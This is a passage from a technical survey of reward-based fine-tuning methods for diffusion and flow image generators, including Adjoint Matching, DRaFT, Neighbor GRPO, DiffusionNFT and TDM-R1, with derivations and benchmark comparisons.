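Suppose the start is a single number a drawn from N(0, s²), and the path adds independent noise with total variance 1 − s². The base outputs then follow N(0, 1) whatever s is, and s² is the share of their variance that comes from the start. Let the reward be r(x) = x and λ = 1. Multiplying the density of N(0, 1) by eˣ shifts its mean by 1, so the target is N(1, 1).

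Given a start a, the base model's outputs follow N(a, 1 − s²). Tilting this distribution by eˣ raises its mean by its variance, which gives N(a + 1 − s², 1 − s²). Averaging over all starts gives N(1 − s², 1). Optimal steering therefore achieves the full shift of 1 when s = 0, half of it when the start determines half the variance (s² = 1/2), and none in the deterministic limit s = 1.

A steering push u raises the reward at a rate of σu and incurs a penalty at a rate of u²/2, so the best push is u = σ, which moves the output at a rate of σ². Over the whole path, this movement adds up to the variance of the added noise, 1 − s². Tilting the distribution of the starting noise would add the missing s².

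### How much noise is enough

For a rectified flow, the memoryless schedule is σₜ = √(2t/(1 − t)). It is infinite at pure noise (t = 1), which removes the sample's dependence on its starting noise, and falls to zero at the finished image (t = 0). Flow-GRPO uses the same schedule with a constant a = 0.7 in place of √2, so it adds about a quarter as much variance at each step.

With exact continuous sampling, Flow-GRPO's schedule would also forget the starting noise, but real samplers have to cut off the part where the noise level becomes infinite. For a flow model whose data follow N(0, 1), counting only the noise added after t = 0.9, the correlation between the state at that time and the output is (0.1/√0.82) to the power a²/2. This is 0.11 for the memoryless schedule and 0.58 for a = 0.7. With a linear reward, optimal steering would miss about 1% of the shift under the memoryless schedule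 and a third with a = 0.7. Noise in the first step would reduce both shortfalls somewhat.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also proved that among such schedules, only σₜ = √(2t/(1 − t)) lets users switch to any other sampler after fine-tuning, including the ODE sampler, and still get the tilted distribution. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The sampler with this schedule exactly reverses the process that adds noise to clean images. Optimal steering changes how likely each clean image is, but not how noise turns it into noisy states. The fine-tuned velocity is therefore the one an ordinary flow model would learn from images drawn from the tilted distribution, and it works with every sampler. Other schedules lack this guarantee, which may partly explain why Sheng and colleagues saw reward disappear when they switched to deterministic sampling.

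To measure the bias on images, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a flow model on ImageReward with two noise schedules. The mean reward reached 0.88 with the memoryless schedule but only 0.01 with a constant noise level of 1. The base model scored −0.92 with the ODE sampler. The lower reward under constant noise fits the theory, but the bias may not explain the whole gap. In the Gaussian example, a constant level of 1 would lose only about a fifth of the shift, and the schedule also changes how easily training can steer each part of the path.

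### Turning the control problem into a regression

Write W(x, t) for the expected final reward from state x, minus the steering cost still to come. The optimal push follows its gradient:

u(x, t) = (σₜ/λ)·∇ₓW(x, t)

Adjoint Matching estimates this gradient from one sampling path at a time and trains the network to match the estimate. Each update has three stages.

1. The program generates images with the memoryless sampler and stores the paths.
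2. It computes the gradient of the reward at the finished image, ã₀ = ∇r(x₀), and carries it back along the path with the chain rule, ãₜ = ãₜ₋ₕ + h·∇b(xₜ, t)ᵀãₜ₋ₕ. The result shows how a small change in xₜ would have changed the reward.
3. It treats the paths and the vectors ãₜ as fixed data and adjusts the weights to reduce

Σₜ ‖(2/σₜ)·(v_θ − v_base) + (σₜ/λ)·ãₜ‖²

The plus sign is there because the velocity points towards noise, so moving the image in direction ãₜ means subtracting from the velocity.

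The second stage uses only the base model's drift. The full chain rule would also track how a change in xₜ alters later pushes and the penalty on them. At the optimum, these two effects cancel on average because the push already balances reward against the penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the version without them the lean adjoint, and proved that the optimal control is still the only point where the loss has zero gradient. *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from classical control theory, for noise that depends only on time. Away from the optimum, the lean loss has a different gradient from the original objective, but it varies less from path to path.

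Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward, so it cannot use GenEval, but it has the advantage of taking its gradient from the finished image. Several other gradient-based methods use a rough estimate of that image instead, and Lee and colleagues attribute the methods' early bias to this. The backward pass takes time, though, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes this as a serious drawback for large models, which need small steps for an accurate gradient.

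### What Adjoint Matching achieved

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained on 40,000 prompts with 40-step paths and tested on 1,000 other prompts. They compared Adjoint Matching with ordinary backpropagation through the same control problem and with DRaFT-1, which backpropagates the reward through the last sampling step only. The scores below come from the ODE sampler. "Weight" in the table is the factor that multiplies ImageReward in training (1/λ).

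| Model | ImageReward (trained on) | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.92 | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| Ordinary backpropagation, weight 12,500 | −0.55 | 29.28 | 18.82 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint Matching, weight 1,000 | 0.45 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, weight 12,500 | 0.78 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

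DRaFT-1 scored higher on the reward that both methods optimised. Adjoint Matching did better on prompt fidelity and PickScore, about equally well on HPSv2, and kept much more variety. Its updates took 156 seconds, against 152 for ordinary backpropagation, so the large gap between those two rows comes from the loss and not from extra computation.

These results are good evidence of efficient optimisation with less over-optimisation, but they do not show that the model reached the tilted distribution. A weight of 12,500 means a λ of 0.00008. In the exact tilted distribution, an ImageReward advantage of only 0.001 would multiply an image's odds by about 270,000. Nearly all the probability would be on the highest-reward images, yet the fine-tuned model averaged 0.78 and kept two thirds of the base model's diversity. The reward was also still rising, from 0.22 after 250 updates to 0.78 after 1,000,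 so some of the diversity probably remained because training stopped early.

The implementation also departs from the theory. Early steps produce very large loss terms, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues capped each term. About three quarters of the terms from the first ten steps exceeded the cap and contributed no gradient. The researchers also added slightly more noise near the end of the path than the theory specifies, because this sped up training.

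The memoryless sampler also needs many steps. In ten steps, the fine-tuned model scored −2.10 with memoryless noise and 0.61 with the ODE sampler. So fine-tuning can improve a model that later runs deterministically in ten steps, but the training paths have to be longer.

### Dropping the noisy sampler and the reward gradient

Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) keeps the control problem but removes the noisy sampling path, the backward pass and the reward gradient. It relies on the fact that optimal steering leaves the noising rule unchanged. At the optimum, generating an image with any sampler and then adding noise, as in pretraining, therefore gives a correctly distributed pair of clean image and noisy state.

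To avoid the reward's gradient, Bergmeister and colleagues use the identity behind policy gradients, but apply it to the probability of the clean image given the noisy state. For the pretraining mixture, the gradient of that log-probability has a simple formula in terms of the velocity. The network then learns to match the target

v_base(xₜ, t) + (r(x₀)/λ)·[(ε − x₀) − v_θ(xₜ, t)]

where ε is the noise added to x₀, so ε − x₀ is the usual pretraining target for this image. With rewards measured relative to the average of the group, a good image pulls the velocity towards its own pretraining target and a bad one pushes the velocity away. Each image supplies eight training examples with different noise, for the price of one sampling run and one reward evaluation.

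RAM also leaves out the gradient of the future steering cost. This is harmless in the one-dimensional case because the best push is the same at every position, so the cost has no gradient. In general, RAM's solution matches the tilted distribution only to first order in the reward. Bergmeister and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the term, but each had high variance or required another computationally heavy pass along a stored path.

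RAM was compared with Flow-GRPO's published results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. ImageReward served as a check on separate prompts, and the base model scored 0.82 on it.

| Task | Method | Updates | Task score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | over 5,000 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | RAM | 270 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 1,200 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Text accuracy | RAM | 60 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
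| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | over 3,000 | 23.31 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | RAM | 300 | 23.67 | 1.36 |

Each RAM update took slightly less computation than a Flow-GRPO update, so the savings in training are real. On the text task, RAM was more accurate but produced worse images, and Bergmeister and colleagues note that stopping earlier or using a smaller reward weight would shift the balance between the two. None of their five quality metrics measures variety, which Flow-GRPO lost when it trained on PickScore without a penalty.

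In experiments on few-step generators, *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that methods using the reward's gradient were the most effective whenever the reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute.

### Two separate needs for noise

Computing a likelihood requires only a little noise. If s² = 0.99 in the one-dimensional case, the path adds a variance of just 0.01, which is enough for Flow-GRPO to compute its ratios. However, the optimum under the path penalty would have a mean of 0.01 instead of 1. Adjoint Matching never compares step probabilities, but it needs enough noise to make the final sample independent of the starting noise.

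A method can also avoid the likelihood problem by giving up the tilted target. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* derives losses for deterministic control and treats the tilted distribution as an unnecessary restriction. Without noise during sampling, the penalty on steering cannot be a KL divergence between paths, and using a different penalty usually changes the solution. Suppose the base sampler returns its standard normal starting noise unchanged, the reward is −x²/2, and the penalty is half the squared change in velocity. The best policy moves every z to z/2, so the outputs have a variance of 1/4, while the tilted distribution at λ = 1 has a variance of 1/2.

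RAM needs neither step probabilities nor a noisy sampler, because it adds noise after the image is finished. It still trains the velocity at each instant, whereas a one-step generator maps noise directly to an image. Bergmeister and colleagues leave the extension to flow maps for future work.

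## DRaFT, Neighbor GRPO and DiffusionNFT, which fine-tune without a noisy sampler

Flow-GRPO uses noise during sampling to give each step a probability, and Adjoint Matching uses it to reach the reward-tilted distribution. Several other methods raise the reward without using noise for either purpose. They differentiate the reward through the sampler, compare images generated from the same or similar starting noise, or train only on finished images. Most of them don't guarantee what the final distribution will be, but they can use fast deterministic samplers.

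### Differentiating the reward through the sampler

With an ODE sampler, the finished image is a differentiable function of the weights and the starting noise. If the reward is differentiable too, a program can apply the chain rule all the way from the score back to the weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, called this method DRaFT. It maximises the average reward over prompts and starting noises:

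J(θ) = E[r(G_θ(z, prompt))]

The distribution of z does not depend on the weights, so the gradient moves inside the average and no log-probability appears. The method needs no randomness beyond drawing the starting noise.

For a sampler with steps xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·v_θ(xₜ, t), the gradient is a sum with one term per step:

∇_θ r = −h·Σₜ (∂v_θ(xₜ, t)/∂θ)ᵀ·Jₜᵀ·∇r(x₀)

Here Jₜ describes how a small change in the state after that step alters the finished image. It is a product of matrices, one for each later step, and can grow very fast. If every step amplified some change by 5%, fifty steps would amplify it more than elevenfold. Clark and colleagues measured larger gradients the further back they went.

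The sum also takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the internal values from every run of the network. To save memory, Clark and colleagues used LoRA and stored only the input to each step. They recomputed the rest during the backward pass, which adds computation. Lee and colleagues still consider the full gradient impractical because of the memory it needs.

To fix this, DRaFT-K treats the state K steps before the end as a constant, so only the last K terms of the sum remain. This worked better than keeping the full sum, even though it ignores most of the path. On the aesthetic reward, results got worse as K rose above 10, and K = 1 gave the most reward per unit of computation. Training on the last step still changes the early ones, because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues applied the trained weights during only part of the sampling run and found that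 both the early and the late steps had contributed to the result.

A variant called DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to each of several copies of the finished image, removes it with the network, and averages the reward gradients. With two copies, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1, for roughly 10% more computation.

The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the aesthetic predictor and 45 prompts that each named an animal. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4, and DRaFT maximised this reward over 200 times faster. But DRaFT's images first improved and then collapsed into near-copies of one another. Its objective has no penalty for moving away from the base model. Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but scaling down the LoRA weights after training worked best. This moves the model part of the way back towards the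 base model.

The reward must be differentiable, but some rewards that aren't can be replaced with versions that are. Standard JPEG software has no gradient, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version and trained on that. They also replaced yes-or-no object detection with the detector's confidence scores. Where no such rewriting is possible, researchers can train a neural network to imitate the reward and differentiate the network instead, though its errors add to those of the reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method of this kind for models that generate in one or two steps.

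### Comparing images from neighbouring starts

Without a gradient, a method has to learn from differences between scored images. He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, obtain those differences from the starting noise and leave the rest of the sampling run deterministic. They draw one noise vector z* and make G neighbours of it:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = √(1 − σ²)·z* + σ·δ⁽ⁱ⁾

where each δ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a fresh Gaussian vector. The square root keeps every neighbour a standard Gaussian, so the generator receives the kind of noise it expects. Two neighbours have a correlation of 1 − σ², which is 0.91 for σ = 0.3. The ODE sampler then turns each neighbour into an image, and the reward function scores it.

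GRPO still needs probabilities, and the ODE has none. Neighbor GRPO supplies a substitute. It picks one path as the anchor and recomputes one of its steps with the current weights, which gives a state yₜ. It then assigns each path i in the group the probability

π(i) = exp(−‖xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − yₜ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖²)

so that the paths closest to the anchor are the most probable. Only yₜ depends on the weights. The ratios, advantages and clipping of GRPO then apply as before.

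Neighbor GRPO uses this probability for training, but the sampler never draws from it. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so at the first update the gradient with respect to the anchor reduces to 2·Σᵢ Aᵢ·xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾. This vector points away from the low-reward neighbours and towards the high-reward ones. Neighbor GRPO therefore estimates the direction of increasing reward from reward values alone.

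One anchor is enough to compute an update from the whole group, whereas DanceGRPO has to run the network with gradients for every image. He et al. used 4 anchors for groups of 12. They also generated the images with DPM++, a more accurate ODE solver that needs fewer steps. The table compares models that started from FLUX.1-dev. All three methods used HPSv2.1 as a training reward, but none used UnifiedReward, another model of human preferences.

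| Model | Sampling steps in training | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | – | 0.310 | 0.389 | 3.21 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.371 | 0.364 | 3.16 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 238 | 0.366 | 0.382 | 3.26 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 45 | 0.366 | 0.391 | 3.33 |

In a survey, 46 people preferred Neighbor GRPO's images to those of the two baselines in 72% and 61% of comparisons. Training on three preference models at once provided part of the protection against over-optimisation. When He and colleagues trained on HPSv2.1 alone, the CLIP score fell to 0.368, about as far as with MixGRPO.

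The size of the neighbourhood, set by σ, also matters. The HPSv2.1 score peaked at 0.379 with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the images differed too little, and the score reached only 0.357. With σ = 1, the starting noises are unrelated, and both the HPSv2.1 and UnifiedReward scores were lower than with σ = 0.5.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala et al., 2026) compares only two images at a time. Both start from the same noise, and the sampler re-randomises about 0.25% of the remaining noise at each step, so the images share a layout but differ in details. The method treats the whole sampling run as a single action and computes no step probabilities. It shifts every step on both paths in the direction Δr·Δx, where Δx is the difference between the finished images and Δr is the difference between their rewards.

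For a small difference, Δr is approximately ∇r·Δx, which gives

(Δr·Δx)·∇r ≈ (∇r·Δx)² ≥ 0

So each pair gives a direction that raises the reward or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. Flow-GRPO's updates, which follow the random noise at each step, improve the reward on average, but McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of them may lower it. Their own method relies on another assumption, that a change at an intermediate step changes the image in roughly the same direction. They can prove this only under conditions that real models may not meet.

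Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on PickScore plus a prompt-following reward, which used a vision-language model to check whether the image matched its caption. Prompt following was measured on a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench.

| Version | Score after 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Flow-GRPO with a better noisy sampler | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| Finite Difference Flow Optimization | 82.1 | 84.3 |
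| The same, with one path of each pair deterministic | 79.8 | 84.0 |
| The same, with the true reward gradient | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| The same, with that gradient backpropagated through the steps | 66.7 | 68.8 |

About half of the gain at 200 epochs came from the better sampler alone, so the noise in Flow-GRPO's updates is only part of its problem. In the last two rows, which are relevant to DRaFT, using the exact reward gradient at the finished image worked no better than comparing two images, and backpropagating that gradient through the sampling steps made the results much worse.

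The method loses variety about as fast as Flow-GRPO does for the same gain in reward. But it needs few enough images that one of the researchers could replace the reward model. This person chose between the two images in each of 3,200 pairs over about four hours, while the image model trained on the choices.

### Adding noise to finished images

A third group of methods trains without using the steps the sampler took to make an image. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates images with any sampler, keeps only the finished images and their rewards, and then adds noise to the images as in pretraining. For an image x₀ and fresh noise ε, the ordinary training target is u = ε − x₀. DiffusionNFT changes what the network learns from this target according to the reward.

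It first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1. An average image for its prompt gets 0.5, a very good one 1 and a very bad one 0. The loss then has a positive and a negative branch:

L = r·‖v₊ − u‖² + (1 − r)·‖v₋ − u‖²

v₊ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old)

v₋ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old)

Here v_old is the velocity predicted by the model that generated the images, and β sets the strength of the update. Both branches contain the same trainable network, v_θ. Fitting the positive branch to good images moves v_θ towards their targets. The negative branch is the positive branch reflected about v_old, so fitting it to bad images moves v_θ away from their targets.

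To find the result, write d = β(v_θ − v_old) and e = u − v_old. The loss becomes

L = ‖d‖² + ‖e‖² − 2(2r − 1)·d·e

and its minimum is at

v_θ = v_old + (1/β)·E[(2r − 1)·(u − v_old) | xₜ]

A very good image has a weight of +1, an average one 0 and a very bad one −1. Reinforce Adjoint Matching uses almost the same target but keeps the fixed base model in the formula. DiffusionNFT instead uses only v_old, a moving average of the trained model. This keeps each round close to the previous one, but the loss does not limit how far the model can move from the base model in total.

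Without the negative branch, rewards collapsed almost at once, although training only on good outputs is a strong baseline for language models. With no lag in v_old, training eventually collapsed, and with too much lag it became very slow.

Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at every step and amplifies the difference. Guidance improves images but doubles the computation. The base model scores 0.24 on GenEval without guidance and 0.63 with it. DiffusionNFT raised the unguided score to 0.98 in about 1,000 updates. Results were worse when Zheng and colleagues generated the training images with a noisy sampler, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise in an image.

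A model trained with DiffusionNFT on five rewards together reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy. On ImageReward, which was not among the five, it scored 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the guided base model. None of these scores measures how varied the images are.

Developers have begun to use DiffusionNFT in full-scale models. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a family of text-to-image models with one to five billion parameters that use it as their final training stage. In each round, the developers generate 12 images for each of 400 prompts, discard the prompts whose images all receive similar scores, and train on the best and worst images from the remaining prompts.

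### Estimating likelihood from denoising errors

Adding noise to a finished image can also give an estimate of its likelihood, which lets ordinary policy-gradient losses work without a sampling path. The estimate is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that the true log-likelihood cannot fall below:

log p_θ(x₀) ≥ −E[w(t)·‖v_θ(xₜ, t) − (ε − x₀)‖²] + constant, with w(t) = (1 − t)/t

The average is over noise levels and noise vectors. The better the network predicts the velocity for noisy versions of an image, the more probable that image is under the model.

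*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM; Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) inserts this estimate into GRPO. In effect, it multiplies each image's ordinary pretraining loss by the image's advantage. At the start of each round, when v_θ still equals v_old, this gives the same gradient as DiffusionNFT up to scale. After that, the two losses restrain the model differently.

Xue and colleagues also explain why DDPO and Flow-GRPO learn slowly. They prove that training on step probabilities has the same optimum as ordinary score matching, apart from errors due to the finite step size, but the network learns from a partly noisy image instead of the clean one. This extra noise takes many samples to average out. For data that follow N(0, 1), their formula gives the target score at t = 0.5 a variance of 2 if it comes from the clean data, 5.2 if it comes from the next state of a ten-step path, and about 20 with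 40 steps. In a pretraining test on small images, the noisy target gave worse image quality for the same amount of training.

In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval without guidance and used ImageReward as a check. The plain policy gradient in the table has no clipping and does not divide by the standard deviation. The proximal loss adds a penalty for moving away from the previous model, and the regression loss fits log-probability ratios to advantages.

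| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Sampling path | SDE | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Plain policy gradient | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plain policy gradient | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Proximal | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| Proximal | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Regression | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| Regression | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 1.35 |
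| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 1.03 |

With the ELBO and a deterministic (ODE) sampler, all four losses scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters much more than the loss. The results are better evidence that the loss matters little than that the estimate matters a lot. With the plain policy gradient and a noisy sampler, the ELBO did slightly worse than the path estimate. Training with the ELBO reached a score of 0.95 only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO when it used the noisy sampler, but 4.68 times faster when it used the deterministic one, which needs about 10 steps instead of 40. The ELBO's main advantage is thus that it permits a deterministic sampler.

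The benefit also doesn't seem to come from an accurate likelihood. Of the three weights Choi and colleagues tested, only (1 − t)/t makes the formula a true lower bound, and it was also the only one that trained unstably. Xue and colleagues also got better results with weights of 1 or t. Choi and colleagues prove that three of their losses have the reward-tilted distribution as their optimum, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods.

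### How large the speed-ups are

The reported gains over Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium vary widely.

| Method | Reward | Reported speed-up | Final score (Flow-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Difference Flow Optimization | PickScore and prompt following | 5× to 19× | 84.3 (79.6) on OneIG-Bench |
| DiffusionNFT | Four tasks, including GenEval | 3× to 25× | 0.98 (0.95) on GenEval |
| AWM | GenEval | 16.5× | 0.985 (0.95) |
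| AWM | PickScore | 34.7× | 24.03 (23.01) |
| ELBO with the proximal loss | GenEval | 4.6× | 0.96 (0.95) |

The measured speed-up over Flow-GRPO depends on how Flow-GRPO is run. McAllister and colleagues measured a speed-up of 19× against Flow-GRPO with 40-step training paths and 5× against its faster 10-step version. Choi and colleagues report that their method is 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, which implies that DiffusionNFT is only about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. In their runs, DiffusionNFT reached 0.95 on GenEval, while AWM reached only 0.89, with an ImageReward of 0.84. They were promoting a competing method and may have tuned the others less carefully. A speed-up of several times is well supported, since every group found one, but speed-ups above tenfold depend on the setup.

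### Which methods could train a one-step generator

DRaFT carries over most directly. With a single step, the sum in its gradient has one term and no matrix product, so fine-tuning needs only the memory of one network run and no truncation. The reward must still be differentiable, and the objective still needs some protection against collapse.

Neighbor GRPO could work with a black-box reward. Its formula can compare finished images as easily as intermediate states, and a one-step generator would produce those images directly from neighbouring noises. He et al. did not go below eight steps. Finite Difference Flow Optimization creates its pairs by adding noise between steps, so a one-step version would have to perturb the starting noise instead. It would then closely resemble Neighbor GRPO with a group of two, where the advantages are +1 and −1 and the first update points from the worse image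 to the better one. Using a single step would also remove the assumption about how intermediate changes affect the final image.

DiffusionNFT, AWM and the other ELBO methods accept images from any sampler, including a deterministic one. But like Reinforce Adjoint Matching, they train a velocity at every noise level, which a one-step generator does not predict. Xue and colleagues suggest using a distilled model to produce the training images faster, though the model trained on them would still need several steps. The ELBO can instead be used to train a separate model that chooses the starting noise. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to average-velocity generators such as MeanFlow, which can cover the whole path in one step. *SeFi-Image* kept reward training and distillation separate by distilling its four-step models from the version not yet trained with DiffusionNFT.

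## TDM-R1 and other methods that fine-tune few-step generators

A developer who wants a generator that is both fast and aligned can fine-tune a slow model and then distil it into a few-step generator, or distil first and then fine-tune. *TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. The generator distilled from a fine-tuned model improved quickly but soon levelled off, while the one trained directly on the reward kept improving and ended higher. Luo, Hu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the teacher's limits. That explanation looks incomplete, because the method used to fine-tune the teacher reaches 0.97 on GenEval in its published version, compared with 0.92 for TDM-R1. Distillation probably loses some of the gain from fine-tuning.

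### Exact rewards for intermediate states

TDM-R1 starts from Trajectory Distribution Matching (TDM), a distillation method whose student takes four deterministic steps. TDM applies the idea behind DMD at every step, so that both the student's intermediate states and its finished images resemble the teacher's. Adding a reward at every step requires a score for each intermediate state, but the reward function can only score finished images.

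The natural score for a state is the average reward of the images that the sampler could make from it:

r(xₜ) = E[r(x₀) | xₜ]

Flow-GRPO in effect estimates this average from a single image. Suppose a noisy sampler turns a state into a correct image 60% of the time. The state's true score is 0.6, but a single run gives either 0 or 1, an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.49. A deterministic sampler can make only one image from the state, so that image's reward is the exact score.

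All the states on a deterministic path lead to the same image and so receive the same reward. These exact scores remove one source of error, but they don't show how much each step contributed to the result. When Luo and colleagues switched to a noisy sampler, training was slower and the final score was lower. Inexact scores may explain only part of this, since TDM trains its student for deterministic sampling and added noise could also make the images worse.

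### A learned reward that has a gradient

Luo and colleagues first tried adding a reinforcement learning loss for slow diffusion models to TDM's distillation loss. The score rose modestly and later fell, and the images were blurry. Losses of this kind, including DiffusionNFT's, amount to reweighted denoising losses, so they still train the network to predict an average image, which is blurry when one step covers a quarter of the path.

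TDM-R1 instead trains a second diffusion model, with weights φ, to imitate the reward. Its surrogate reward for a state is

r̃(xₜ) = b·E[log(p_φ(path)/p_ref(path))] + constant

where "path" is a series of ever noisier versions of xₜ and b is a fixed scale. A state scores well if the φ model is better than a reference model at undoing that noise. The constant depends only on the prompt.

For each prompt, the program generates 24 images and splits them into those with a positive advantage and the rest. It adds up the surrogate rewards on each side, weighting each image by the size of its advantage, and trains φ to reduce

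−log sigmoid(R₊ − R₋)

where R₊ and R₋ are the two sums. In the earlier example with four images of clocks, images A and B have a total weight of 1.64, and C and D have 1.63. Apart from rounding, the weights on the two sides are always equal, so the unknown constant cancels.

The generator then maximises the surrogate reward minus a multiple of TDM's distillation loss. This loss keeps the generator's overall distribution close to the teacher's without tying each path to one of the teacher's. Both terms are differentiable with respect to the image, so their gradients can be backpropagated to the generator's weights, even though the original reward supplied only numbers, not gradients. Luo and colleagues weighted the two terms so that the reward gradient was about twice the size of the distillation gradient.

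The surrogate has to keep learning as the generator changes. With a frozen surrogate, the score rose more slowly and levelled off at a lower value, probably because it had never been trained on the kind of images the generator makes.

### What TDM-R1 achieved

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The last two columns come from DrawBench prompts and metrics that played no part in training.

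| Model | NFE | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 4.07 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 80 | 0.95 | – | 1.03 | 4.01 |
| TDM | 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 4.05 |
| TDM-R1, GenEval reward | 4 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 4.07 |
| TDM-R1, text reward | 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 4.11 |

TDM-R1 comes close to Flow-GRPO's task score with a twentieth of the network evaluations, and its image quality does not fall. Training on either task also slightly improved performance on the other. The surrogate, itself a diffusion model, can also generate images, but it scored only 0.89 on GenEval with 80 evaluations, below the four-step generator it was used to train. None of the metrics measures how much images for the same prompt vary.

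Luo and colleagues also applied TDM-R1 to Z-Image, a model with six billion parameters, using the preference model HPSv3 as the reward. The resulting four-step model scored 0.77 on GenEval, compared with 0.66 for the original, which uses 100 evaluations, and 0.73 for Z-Image-Turbo, a fast version from Z-Image's developers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a rival group, later measured the same three models in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* and got 0.77, 0.66 and 0.76. Their results confirm the gain over the original but reduce the lead over Z-Image-Turbo to less than 0.02. On GenEval2, a newer and harder benchmark, TDM-R1 scored 0.41 and Z-Image-Turbo 0.35.

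### Treating the last step separately

Huang and colleagues keep the sampler random and use the reward's gradient only at the point where sampling stops being random. They target the reward-tilted distribution, with a slow teacher as the base model. DMD already minimises the divergence from the teacher, so adding the reward to its objective combines distillation and alignment.

Each sampling step first predicts a clean image x̂ and the noise ε̂ in the current state. It then builds the next state, at noise level s, as

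(1 − s)·x̂ + s·(cos(a)·ε̂ + sin(a)·ε)

where ε is fresh noise. Since cos²(a) + sin²(a) = 1, the total amount of noise is right for any angle a. Huang and colleagues use 81 degrees, which makes about 98% of the noise variance fresh. At the last step s is zero, so both noise terms vanish and the step is deterministic.

A K-step generator thus has K − 1 random steps with a computable probability, followed by one without. The gradient of the average reward splits accordingly:

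∇_θ E[r] = Σₖ E[r(x₀)·∇_θ log p_θ(xₖ | xₖ₋₁)] + E[(∂G_θ(x_{K−1})/∂θ)ᵀ·∇r(x₀)]

Here xₖ is the state after step k, the sum runs over the K − 1 random steps, and the derivative of G_θ covers only the last step. The first part is the policy gradient that Flow-GRPO uses, and the second is DRaFT's gradient truncated to the last step.

For example, suppose a two-step generator has a single weight θ. The first step draws y from N(θ, s²), the last step outputs x = y + θ, and the reward is x itself. The mean reward is 2θ, so the gradient is 2. The likelihood part is E[(y + θ)(y − θ)]/s², which equals 1, and the direct part is also 1, so leaving out either part would miss half the gradient.

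When K = 1, the sum is empty and only the direct part is left:

∇_θ E[r] = E[(∂G_θ(z)/∂θ)ᵀ·∇r(x₀)]

A one-step version of the method would therefore be DRaFT with a distillation loss that keeps the generator close to the teacher. If the reward were also a black box, DRaFT's reward gradient would be unavailable, and training could use only the distillation loss.

With four steps, the direct part adds little. Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three preference and prompt-matching scores together. Distillation alone gave a PickScore of 22.51, which rose to 23.45 with the likelihood part and to 23.57 with both parts. The direct part did not improve the HPSv2 score. The likelihood part did better when images in a group shared their noise at one of the three random steps, for much the same reason that MixGRPO limits noise to a few steps.

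GenEval provides no gradient, so only the likelihood part could be used there. The four-step model still reached 0.94, slightly above TDM-R1. Huang and colleagues reported only GenEval scores for this model, so the effect on its other images is unknown.

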